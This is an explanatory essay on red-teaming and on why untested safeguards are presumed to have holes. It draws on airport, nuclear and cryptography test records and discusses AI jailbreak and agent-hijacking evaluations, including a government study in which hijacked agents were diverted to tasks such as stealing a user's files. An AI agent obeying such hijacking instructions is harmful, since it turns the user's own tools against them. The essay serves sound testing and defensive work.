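# Red-teaming: why untested safeguards are presumed to have holes, and what adversarial testing can and cannot establish

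## What red-teaming is, and what it is asked to show

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a safeguard, with permission, to find out how it fails. Armies and computer-security teams have used it for decades. Since 2022 it has also become one of the main ways AI developers test their models.

For example, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers and bags at US airports, sends undercover testers through its own checkpoints. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. Managers first tell the airport's security director and the local police that testing is about to start. A tester then queues like any other passenger and tries to get a concealed weapon or dummy bomb past the screeners. Afterwards, the testers meet with the screeners and their supervisors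 to go over what happened.

The tester and the people who planned the attempt are a *red team*, meaning people or programs authorised to attack a system to find its failures. They test a *safeguard*, which is any measure meant to stop a harmful outcome even when someone is trying to cause it. At the checkpoint, the safeguards are the scanner, the officer watching it and the written procedure the officer follows.

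Before the test, somebody has to settle on a *threat model*, which states who the attacker is, what skill, access, time and money they have, and what counts as success. The TSA's written scenarios supply part of the threat model, since each one fixes the purpose of the test, the item and how the tester will carry it. A *hole* is a way past the safeguard that is open to the attacker named in the threat model. For example, a route that only a bribed screener could use is a hole if the threat model includes insiders, but not if it describes a lone passenger. A *clean result* means that the red team found no failure during the test, though the checkpoint may still have holes.

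### What red-teaming is not

Ordinary quality testing uses typical inputs. An engineer who wants to know how well a baggage scanner works might run ten thousand everyday suitcases through it and count the errors. That count predicts errors on similar suitcases fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how often the scanner will catch smugglers, because they look for whatever it misses.

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers can adapt to the system and design inputs that bring out its worst behaviour. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), automated attack methods make red-teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking. A program that runs the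 same stored attacks against every model is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming, however hostile the attacks are.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do without safeguards, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The result shows how much depends on the safeguards, since a model with no dangerous capabilities hardly needs them. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' published safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation first, then safeguards, then an assessment of the remaining risk that often draws on red-teaming.

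In practice, people mix up testing a model's safeguards with testing what the model can do. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of industry exercises and research papers, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that some early work called red-teaming was open-ended exploration of what a base model could do, and that developers sometimes gave expert testers a version of the model without its safety guardrails. So when a test report describes a model producing dangerous material, the first thing to check is whether the safeguards were on.

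An auditor checks whether people followed the procedure. At the time of GAO's review, the TSA had separate offices for auditing and red-teaming, and both used undercover testers. Security Operations looked only at how well officers carried out the standard operating procedures. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including in the procedures and the machines. If every officer followed the procedures and a dummy bomb still reached the gate, an audit would find that the staff had performed perfectly, while a red team would report a hole in the procedure.

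Feffer and colleagues quote older security guidance that red-teaming "is not an audit", on the grounds that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. Everyday usage is looser. *A security warning, buried*, a 2026 CBS News story about checkpoint tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, calls the tests both "red team" testing and "undercover audits".

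### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The origin of the name is less certain. An interviewee in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate* derives "red team" from the Soviet Red Army and the American war-gaming of the 1960s. In either case, the red side was attacking a plan, and people still had to judge whether the attack would have worked in the field.

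Computers gave red teams real systems to break into. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) dates the US military's specific worry about computer security to the arrival of time-sharing in the 1960s. Older machines ran one user's program after another, but a time-sharing machine held several users' programs and data in main memory at once, while the users sat at separate terminals, out of sight of one another and of the operators. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference that programs on such a machine "must be considered to be hostile". By then the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the government, had tried to get around the controls on some early systems.

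Teams that did this kind of work became known as tiger teams. A panel under the consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force in 1972 that the teams had succeeded whenever they tried. One team, drawn from the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE, searched a system called Multics for security problems between about 1972 and 1974, according to Multicians, a website on the system's history. Success no longer depended on an expert's opinion but on whether the team had read the protected file.

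A penetration test is an authorised, simulated attack that produces a list of weaknesses for the owner to fix. Such tests began as demonstrations and became a routine service. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues described how they broke into a major time-sharing system, and wrote that penetration testing was already a recognised and cost-effective tool, useful until better-designed systems came along.

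After the attacks of September 2001, Majumdar and colleagues recount, red-teaming in the security trade expanded beyond isolated technical tests to include physical security and the ways outsiders can deceive staff. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *red team*, reflects this wider job. It defines a team that emulates a potential adversary to show what successful attacks would do and which defences work.

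Red-teaming later spread to language models. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic reported on an exercise in which crowdworkers, told to "make the AI behave badly", produced 38,961 attacks. DeepMind, also an AI developer, used one language model to attack another. In 2023 DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, hosted the biggest public exercise of this kind up to then.

With these systems, it became unclear what counted as a failure. An attacker either gets into a protected file or doesn't, but people disagree about whether a given paragraph is hateful or merely rude. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found that 69 studied only risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. They classed only 19 as dealing solely with outputs that are unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private information. A red team working on a language model therefore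 needs a rule for judging outputs before it can count its successes.

### The dispute over the word

The term "red-teaming" was already loosely defined before AI developers adopted it. A 2017 NDU Press review of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, which recommends the practice as a remedy for biased decision-making, complained of "a small problem of definitions". An essay on the Australian defence site The Forge gives two meanings. In military planning, a red team challenges its own side's assumptions, while in cybersecurity it imitates an attacker.

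The term took on more meanings in AI. The US executive order on AI of 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition does not specify which flaws matter, who should look for them or what happens to the findings. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises, on systems from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at DEF CON, and found no agreement on any of these points. Two of the developers described six or seven months of red-teaming before release, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder targets may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They did not dismiss the practice, though.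 In all six cases the red team had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

A second criticism is that attacking a model cannot reveal some harms. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, had earlier argued from fieldwork and interviews that red-teaming has a specific role in identifying risks but "substantial limits" in reducing real-world harm or judging a system's safety as a whole. They wanted impact assessments, external audits and public consultation alongside it. Majumdar and colleagues similarly argue that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook what emerges when models, users and institutions interact. For example, a tester can get a chatbot to give one piece of bad medical advice, but studying what happens to a clinic whose staff rely on the chatbot for a year requires different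 methods.

These criticisms are strongest against treating red-teaming as a survey of everything that might go wrong. Some practitioners do aim for this. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which finds that AI red-teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", infers from existing practice that the main aim is a comprehensive view of a system's possible harms. Actual coverage looks much less complete. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that current work favours risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy. The criticisms are weaker against the narrower claim that a particular team attacked a particular safeguard under stated conditions and did or did not get through.

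Red-teaming practice still varies. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' models described their work as simulating an adversary, while a risk manager described testing in advance to keep the model from producing harmful content. One interviewee's team worked from a predetermined list of keywords, which is close to ordinary quality testing.

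Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions to attackers varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise required and whether they defined harm. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the instructions and keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Instructions that gave examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that explicitly defined harm with lower ones. The disagreement therefore has practical consequences, since two teams can both "red-team" the same model and get different results because their instructions differ. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project for a specification on red-teaming AI systems, and the first item in its scope is definitions and terminology.

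In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define red-teaming in two ways. Their table of risk-analysis methods describes people or automated systems who pretend to be an adversary and attack. Their glossary has a broader definition, a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse", which doesn't mention an adversary. They treat red-teaming as one method among several, valuable because it adapts to its target, and they note that researchers have questioned whether its results are reliable and reproducible. A reader learns very little from a vendor's statement that a product "has undergone red-teaming" unless the vendor also says who attacked, what they attacked, and what access and time they had.

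### The two questions behind a commission

People who pay for a red team usually want to know two things, which they often ask as one question: whether a safeguard has a hole, and whether failing to find one means there is none. A single example can settle the first. If one tester who fits the threat model gets one dummy bomb through security to the gate, there is a hole, however many earlier attempts failed. Showing that there is no hole is much harder, because a careless search can also find nothing. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

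Examples alone cannot answer the second question, "is it safe enough?" Somebody has to set the standard for "enough", and whether a safeguard meets it depends on how many people will try to get past, how much time and money they would need to find a hole, how bad the outcome would be, and what other defences stand behind the first. A list of attacks, whether successful or failed, contains few of these facts.

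The six exercises in the 2024 survey show how different the two questions are. All six found problematic behaviour, so the answer to the first question was yes each time, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. That may have been reasonable, since developers proposed or made changes in response to the findings, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell from the published accounts whether those changes had fixed the problem. The decisions to release rested on some judgement about how much risk was acceptable, which red-teaming had not supplied. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found no established way to check such a judgement before a developer releases a model.

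## Why a safeguard nobody has attacked is presumed to have holes

The person who commissions a red team has to assume something about the safeguard until the team reports. Security engineers usually assume that it has holes. They base this on several arguments and on what happened when somebody finally ran a serious test.

### The argument

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to close them all. John Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, made this point about airports in *TSA*, his testimony to Congress. The TSA screens more than 1.8 million passengers a day and must not miss one real threat, he said, "yet a terrorist only needs to get it right once".

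In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra points out that if a program has N parts and each has a chance p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly p to the power of N. The same calculation applies to a safeguard. If there are 100 possible ways past it and the designers have a 99% chance of having closed each one, the chance that they closed all 100 is about 37%. With 500 ways past it, the chance is below 1%.

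An attacker is less likely to succeed if they have to get past several safeguards in a row. Three independent layers that each stop nine attackers in ten would together let through one in a thousand. But somebody has to check that the layers exist and work. Roth reported that his testers at airports had found some layers "simply missing".

Designers also tend to test a safeguard against the attacks they built it to stop. An attack that never occurred to them is missing from both the design and the tests, so the tests pass. In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier remarks that anyone, amateur or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The mistake is to treat failing to break one's own algorithm as evidence that nobody else could. Schneier later extended the remark to security systems in general, and he advises asking anyone who vouches for a system what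 they have broken themselves.

Charles Babbage made the same observation in 1864, writing that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of codebreaking seemed convinced they could build an unbreakable cipher. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a more recent example from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student in the early 1970s, he devised an encryption scheme he thought was brilliant. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

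Attackers can use techniques "the designers never thought of", as Schneier puts it in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*. A safeguard's owners may also prefer not to find problems. US nuclear power plants assess their own security, and Public Citizen's *Government Auditor’s Report Highlights NRC’s Failure to Effectively Regulate Nuclear Plant Security* quotes federal auditors' finding that, from the start of 2001 to the middle of 2003, all 104 plants assessed themselves without reporting a single security problem. Blind spots could explain this, and so could a reluctance to report bad news to a regulator. Either way, the self-assessments were weak evidence that the plants were secure.

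An owner learns little more from ordinary use, just as everyday suitcases are a poor test of whether a scanner will catch smugglers. Users do sometimes stumble on a security flaw, so Schneier slightly overstates the point in *Security in the Real World* when he says that no amount of beta testing, in which ordinary users try a product before its release, will find one.

Years without an incident are weak evidence too. The safeguard may have stopped the attackers who tried, or nobody may have tried, or somebody may have got through and kept quiet. For example, an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a widely used operating system can report it to protect its own citizens, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreigners. Ross Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that the agency's incentives favour secrecy.

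Deliberate testing is better than waiting, but it also has a limit. Dijkstra gave the example of a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The testers could only try a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing a program can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence".

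Dijkstra's multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but he wanted all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones it would have to do. The problem is worse for a safeguard, because an attacker chooses which cases it has to handle. A fault in one case out of a billion hardly matters if the cases arrive at random, but it matters a great deal when an attacker is searching for it.

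There are exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testers can prove it correct by trying them all. A lock with a thousand combinations could be tested this way. Dijkstra's alternative was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a sealed box, which requires the designer to have made it simple enough to reason about.

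### Anderson's calculation

Defenders can often spend far more on testing than any attacker, but a short calculation in Anderson's 2001 paper shows why that may not be enough.

He imagines a large software product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which would take a tester 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find. The attacker has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of experts and help from allied governments, which together provide 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

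If a system has a million bugs and each turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing, testers will find a bug about once every 1,000 hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours in the first year therefore finds about one bug, while a defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, and nothing directs the defender to the bug the attacker found, so the chance that the defender has found it too is about 1%.

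Anderson instead printed 100,000 bugs for the defender and a 10% chance, both ten times what his inputs give. These figures would be about right if the defender had 100,000,000 hours a year. The error makes the defender look better off than the inputs imply, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's argument.

The table below uses his stated inputs. The chance that the defender has found a given bug after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000), which allows for the defender finding the same bug more than once.

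| Defender's testing so far | Different bugs found | Chance that the attacker's first bug is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours (1 year) | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 million hours (10 years) | about 95,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion hours (100 years) | about 632,000 | 63% |
| 2.3 billion hours (230 years) | about 900,000 | 90% |

Over ten years the attacker finds about ten bugs. The chance that the defender has found all ten by then is less than one in ten billion. Anderson concludes that even a modestly resourced attacker can break anything "large and complex", as long as it has enough separate vulnerabilities for the statistics to apply.

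He considers three ways out of this problem. The first is that most bugs have nothing to do with security. If only 1% do, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, which means recruiting 100 volunteers or trading information with other attackers. This is harder, but 100,000 hours is still only a hundredth of the defender's yearly testing time, which gives the defender a 1% chance of finding the same bug.

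The second is to remove a whole class of bugs with a single fix, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run). Anderson's example is a fix that removes half of the security-critical bugs. In his model, this only doubles the time the attacker needs to find one.

The third way out changes the result much more. If designers make the security-critical part of the system very small, it may have so few bugs that they can find every one. With ten bugs instead of a million, the attacker would need 100 million hours on average to find one. Anderson doubted that software makers would do this, because it would make applications harder to write and drive away the developers they depend on.

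The model's assumption that every bug is equally hard to find favours the attacker. In practice some bugs are easier to find, so both sides will tend to find the same ones first, and the defender's chance of having found the attacker's bug will be better than 1%. The calculation is a poor guide to the exact odds for any real product, but it does show that a long list of repaired bugs is little evidence about the ones that remain without knowing roughly how many there were to begin with.

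### What happened when people tested

The most complete record comes from cryptography. In 2017 NIST, the US standards agency, posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography, which covers encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anyone could then try to break them. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracked all 69 until November 2023, by which time researchers had broken 33 of them, or 48%. They broke 21 during the first round, which ended in January 2019, and 12 of the remaining 48 later.

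Bernstein counted a scheme as broken only if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, the standard cipher whose strength NIST had set as the minimum. He counted unclear cases as unbroken, and he warned that the true failure rate could be much higher.

These were mostly serious designs, and the people who submitted them had presumably removed the weaknesses they could see. Bernstein tested the hypothesis that at least 90% of submissions to such a competition would be secure, and the results contradict it. Selection by NIST didn't help much. Researchers later broke 10 of the 28 original submissions that the agency took into the second round. If each had a 10% chance of failing, ten or more failures would happen about once in 4,000 tries. That figure assumes the schemes were independent, but four of the ten were closely related and were broken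 together. Bernstein also cites an earlier analysis of 15 submissions to the AES competition, which estimated a one in three chance that somebody would publicly break a submission within a year.

The best-known failure rate comes from airports. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, citing officials briefed on the inspector general's results. Government officials then confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

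The official results are still classified. Roth, whose office ran the tests, could tell Congress only that they were "disappointing and troubling", with failures in technology, procedures and human performance. He said his office had tested eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at every one. The news reports had described tests at dozens of airports, so the 67 of 70 figure is best treated as a well-sourced leak whose details nobody outside the government can check.

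In 2013 John Pistole, who then ran the TSA, told Congress that red-team testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew the agency's procedures and could prepare items that even the best real terrorists could not. If so, failing to stop them would be weak evidence that ordinary attackers could get through. But Roth said that his testers in 2015 were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Although they worked for the department and may have known more about checkpoints than most passengers do, the "super terrorist" description doesn't fit them well.

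Even after many tests, a safeguard can be full of holes if nobody repairs it properly. Auditors had tested airport screening before the 2015 exercise. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. He also told a House subcommittee that the TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results (Defense Daily, *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). In 2014 his office found no improvement in the screening of checked baggage since a 2009 review, despite more than $550 million of investment.

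Later airport tests also went badly. For *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source familiar with a new classified report whether the failure rate was 80%, and were told they were "in the ballpark". The source called this an improvement on 2015. The public summary by the inspector general's office (DHS OIG, 2017) confirms that testers found vulnerabilities but gives no rate. The office issued another report in November 2025 that also raised serious concerns, according to CBS News, but there is no published rate for that one either.

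Mock assaults on US nuclear plants come closer to a true first test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began staging them in 1991 to see whether guards could stop attackers from reaching and destroying safety equipment. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that guards at 27 of the 57 (47%) could not prevent a simulated meltdown.

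Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security, and he thinks the regulator has been too soft on the industry. But the official account of the exercises gives no reason to think they were too hard. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), based on reports on 80 exercises, found that plants strengthened their defences beyond normal levels for the test. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, participants sometimes carried rubber guns, and the exercises did not test the full "design basis threat", the NRC's name for its threat model. Lyman describes a stronger attacking side, helped by contractors who had served in US Special Forces. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's description of the attackers, though Lyman agrees that the plants had strengthened their defences beforehand.

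Testers have also found holes in two newer kinds of safeguard, the screening of DNA orders and the protections on AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that it could break every AI system it tested.

### How far to trust the record

Test results are more likely to reach the public when the failures are spectacular. The 2015 airport figure became public because officials told reporters about it, and they might not have done so if the result had been 3 failures in 70. A department spokesperson responded at the time that the numbers in these reports never look good.

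Testers also look where they expect to find holes. In its 2019 review of the TSA's covert tests, GAO wanted the agency to base more of them on risk. This makes sense when an agency with limited staff wants to find the most dangerous holes, but it means that the failure rate in these tests is not the failure rate of the whole system. Counting well-known red-team successes would therefore overstate how often untested safeguards fail.

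We can avoid this by looking at programmes that tested everything. Bernstein included all 69 submissions so that he could not pick a group with interesting results. The nuclear programme was nearly complete by 1998, which limits how misleading its failure rate could be. The rate for all 68 plants would be 40% if the 11 untested plants would all have passed, and 56% if they would all have failed. The programme later covered the rest. According to NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, each of the 65 sites in the country had been evaluated before September 2001.

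Even complete programmes do not fully remove the bias. A regulator that stages mock assaults on every plant probably already had doubts about the guards. Attention also varies within a programme. Bernstein found that, among submissions still unbroken when NIST made its selection, researchers later broke 10 of the 28 that it chose but only 2 of the 20 that it passed over. One of his hypotheses is that NIST's choice drew more attackers to the chosen schemes. Another is that NIST favoured fast schemes and that fast schemes are less secure. If the first hypothesis is right, some of the 18 unbroken schemes that NIST passed over may have survived only because fewer people attacked them.

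Other biases make safeguards look better than they are. The nuclear plants brought in extra defences before the tests. Defense Daily reported that TSA officials alerted their field staff in 2006 to undercover tests of airport access controls, describing the testers' methods and one of the testers. Bernstein left out attacks that might work but whose cost was unclear.

All this suggests ignoring the 95% figure for safeguards in general. The two complete programmes had failure rates of a little under one half, in fields where the designers were competent and knew that somebody would attack. Those rates can't reliably be converted into a precise probability for, say, a bank's new fraud filter, but they are far too high for the bank to assume that the filter works because it looks well designed.

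### What the presumption means

When nobody competent has attacked a safeguard, the presumption that it has holes puts the burden of proof on the people who say it works. They have to produce evidence, and the people who doubt it don't have to point to a particular hole.

Anderson's paper gives an example from banking. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways too, but the mechanism is plausible because a bank that has to prove its case has a reason to find its own weaknesses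 first.

The holes in an untested safeguard may not be serious. Of the 33 broken submissions in Bernstein's count, researchers had demonstrated attacks on about 20, some of which took only seconds. For the others, they had estimated how many operations an attack would take. The highest estimate was around 2^121, far more than any computer could perform, so that attack did not put users' messages at practical risk. The scheme still failed to meet the standard it was entered for, which is a good reason not to choose it.

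Even if a safeguard has a hole, a given attacker may not be able to find or use it. A shop worried about opportunistic thieves can reasonably ignore a weakness that only an intelligence agency could exploit. Using an untested safeguard can also be reasonable when little is at stake, or when the alternative is no safeguard at all. The presumption only rules out using an untested safeguard to justify a larger risk, such as releasing something dangerous because the safeguard is expected to contain it.

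### Whether it can ever be discharged

The presumption that a safeguard has holes would be useless to someone deciding whether to install it if the safeguard's owner could never meet the burden of proof. If testing never shows the absence of holes, a sceptic can answer every passed test by saying that the next attacker might succeed. Bernstein describes a published model of cryptography with this problem. It treats every scheme as breakable, with the chance of finding a break approaching 100% as researchers spend more time on it. A break would confirm the model, and if nobody finds one, researchers just haven't spent enough time yet. Bernstein notes that it isn't obvious how to get a testable prediction out of the model.

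The objection is right that testing can't provide certainty, but no other method can either. The programmer Ron Jeffries calls Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence "formally correct, and completely misleading". He argues that inspections and formal proofs can't guarantee the absence of errors either, yet all these techniques can reduce errors to whatever level people are willing to pay for. That is optimistic for security, where an attacker looks for the remaining errors. Still, evidence that falls short of proof can give a buyer enough confidence to make a decision.

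The presumption should weaken as qualified attackers try and fail, and the record suggests this is right. Researchers broke 30% of the post-quantum submissions in the first round, and 25% of the survivors over nearly five more years. A scheme that had survived the first round was less likely to be broken than a new one, but a one in four chance of failure is still alarming for something meant to protect the world's communications.

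The nuclear plants improved more. Lyman estimates that 5% to 10% now fail their mock assaults each year, compared with 47% in the 1990s. In one later year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity*, guards repelled 64 mock attacks and failed against one, though the NRC had given that plant's owner more than a month's notice. Some of the improvement may come from easier tests, since Lyman also says the NRC has gradually weakened the programme. But Lyman, who has no obvious motive to flatter the plants, accepts that their security is significantly better than it was.

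A scheme that has survived years of attack can still be broken. NIST advanced one submission to the fourth round of its competition a few weeks before researchers published a fast attack that broke it. Bernstein also points out that any process that drops broken schemes will appear to have a perfect record when it makes its choice, because nobody has had time to find the next attack.

A failed attack is better evidence for a safeguard when the attackers are skilled. Schneier would accept only years of analysis by the best cryptographers as evidence for a new cipher. The attackers' independence also matters. Lyman reports that in April 2026 the NRC decided that by 2028 it would stop running the mock assaults itself and instead observe exercises run by the plant owners. David Orrik, who led the NRC's testing team in the 1990s, called a similar proposal before 2001 "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping".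 Owners may still run demanding exercises, but if they also choose the attackers and the scenarios, a successful defence will give outsiders less reason to drop the presumption that the safeguard has holes than it did when the NRC chose both.

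## Setting the terms: the claim, the attacker and the way of searching

Before hiring a red team, whoever commissions the test has to decide what claim it should be able to refute, what kind of attacker to imitate, what the testers may see, which version of the product they will attack and who the testers will be. Each decision affects the result. In one US government test, the measured success rate of attacks on the same AI model rose from 11% to 81% when the testers wrote better attacks.

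### Writing a claim that a test could refute

Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot with a filter meant to stop it from helping people make banned chemicals, and promises that "the filter is robust". No test could refute this, because if a tester gets past the filter, the vendor can reply that the tester was unusually skilled or took unusually long, or that the chatbot's answers were too vague to be useful.

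A bounded claim rules out these replies by naming the attacker, the budget, the domain and the success criterion. For example, the vendor could claim that a person with no training in chemistry, using an ordinary paid account for up to 40 hours, cannot get correct answers from the chatbot to more than two of 20 listed questions about banned chemicals. If one such tester gets three correct answers, the claim is false. Having chemists write down the correct answers before the test helps prevent disputes about them afterwards.

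The claim doesn't cover a trained chemist, or a group with a month to work on it. The commissioner should check that it covers the people they are worried about, because a vendor can make almost any safeguard pass by writing a narrow enough claim.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes a five-step process for testing safeguards against misuse, which starts with developers stating what their safeguards have to achieve. Some published policies do this only partly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that calls for red-teaming to show that "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. This describes the attacker and the harm in general terms, but the review found no numerical thresholds for the safeguards, so people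 could still disagree about whether one success in 20 attempts meant the safeguards had failed.

Some researchers would leave the attacker's budget out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are techniques that get an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. They would not call a defence secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics chips could defeat it in 24 hours.

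That is a sensible standard for researchers who propose a defence for others to copy, but it is less useful to someone choosing a product. UK testers have broken every AI system they tried, so a claim that any of these systems can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources would probably be false. The buyer still needs to know whether a novice would take an afternoon or a year to break a particular system.

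### The threat model in three parts

A bounded claim already contains a rough threat model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a more exact version for tests of AI models, written M = (s, D, C), where s is the success criteria, D is a distribution of attackers' goals, and C is the conditions they work under. Together these define the probability that an attack made under conditions C, on a goal drawn at random from D, gets a response that meets s. An attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have got past the safeguard, estimates that probability, so two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same probability.

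The success criteria are a rule that takes a request and the model's response and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A rule can be precise but useless, like the paper's example of one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful. A more common mistake is to count every answer to a harmful request as a success, even if the answer is wrong. The chemistry claim avoids this by counting only correct answers.

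The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers want answered and how often each comes up. Testers often get this wrong by using requests that aren't harmful. One study used 160 supposedly harmful requests in 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* checked the ten requests about political activities against one company's policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high attack success rate on those ten requests would therefore be little evidence that the model is unsafe.

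Nobody knows how often real attackers will pursue each goal, so any distribution over goals is partly a guess. A commissioner who only wants to know whether there is a hole doesn't need a distribution, but one who wants a rate should ask for the results on each goal separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

The conditions include the attackers' skill, information, time and number of attempts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) looks at three ways of testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: automated tests, expert red-teaming, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Each method assumes a different attacker, and the results of the last two depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks. People often act on such studies without clearly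 knowing when the studies' assumptions stop holding.

### How far the terms can move a result

The rise from 11% to 81% came in a test of an AI agent, a model that can act for its user, for example by reading email and sending files. An attacker who hijacks an agent gets it to carry out the attacker's task as well as, or instead of, the user's. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described the experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

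The staff started with a public test suite that gives an agent ordinary jobs in four simulated settings and includes attacks meant to divert it to harmful ones. The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the jobs in one setting. They measured the results on jobs they had held back, so that attacks that only worked on the practice jobs wouldn't count as successes. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

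The 11% figure came from attacks that people had written before this version of the model existed, and this version resisted them much better than the previous one had. Real attackers could also have looked for the new version's particular weaknesses, so a buyer who saw only that figure might have wrongly thought the agent was fairly safe.

The number of attempts mattered too. On a set of five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each. With 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, and the average would have been close to 100%. More likely, some attacks worked nearly every time and others almost never did, however often the testers repeated them.

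Success rates also differed widely across the five tasks behind the 57% average, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The success rate for the theft was low, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because a theft would do far more damage than the email. Anyone commissioning a test of an agent that handles confidential files should ask for the theft result separately.

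### Choosing what the team may see

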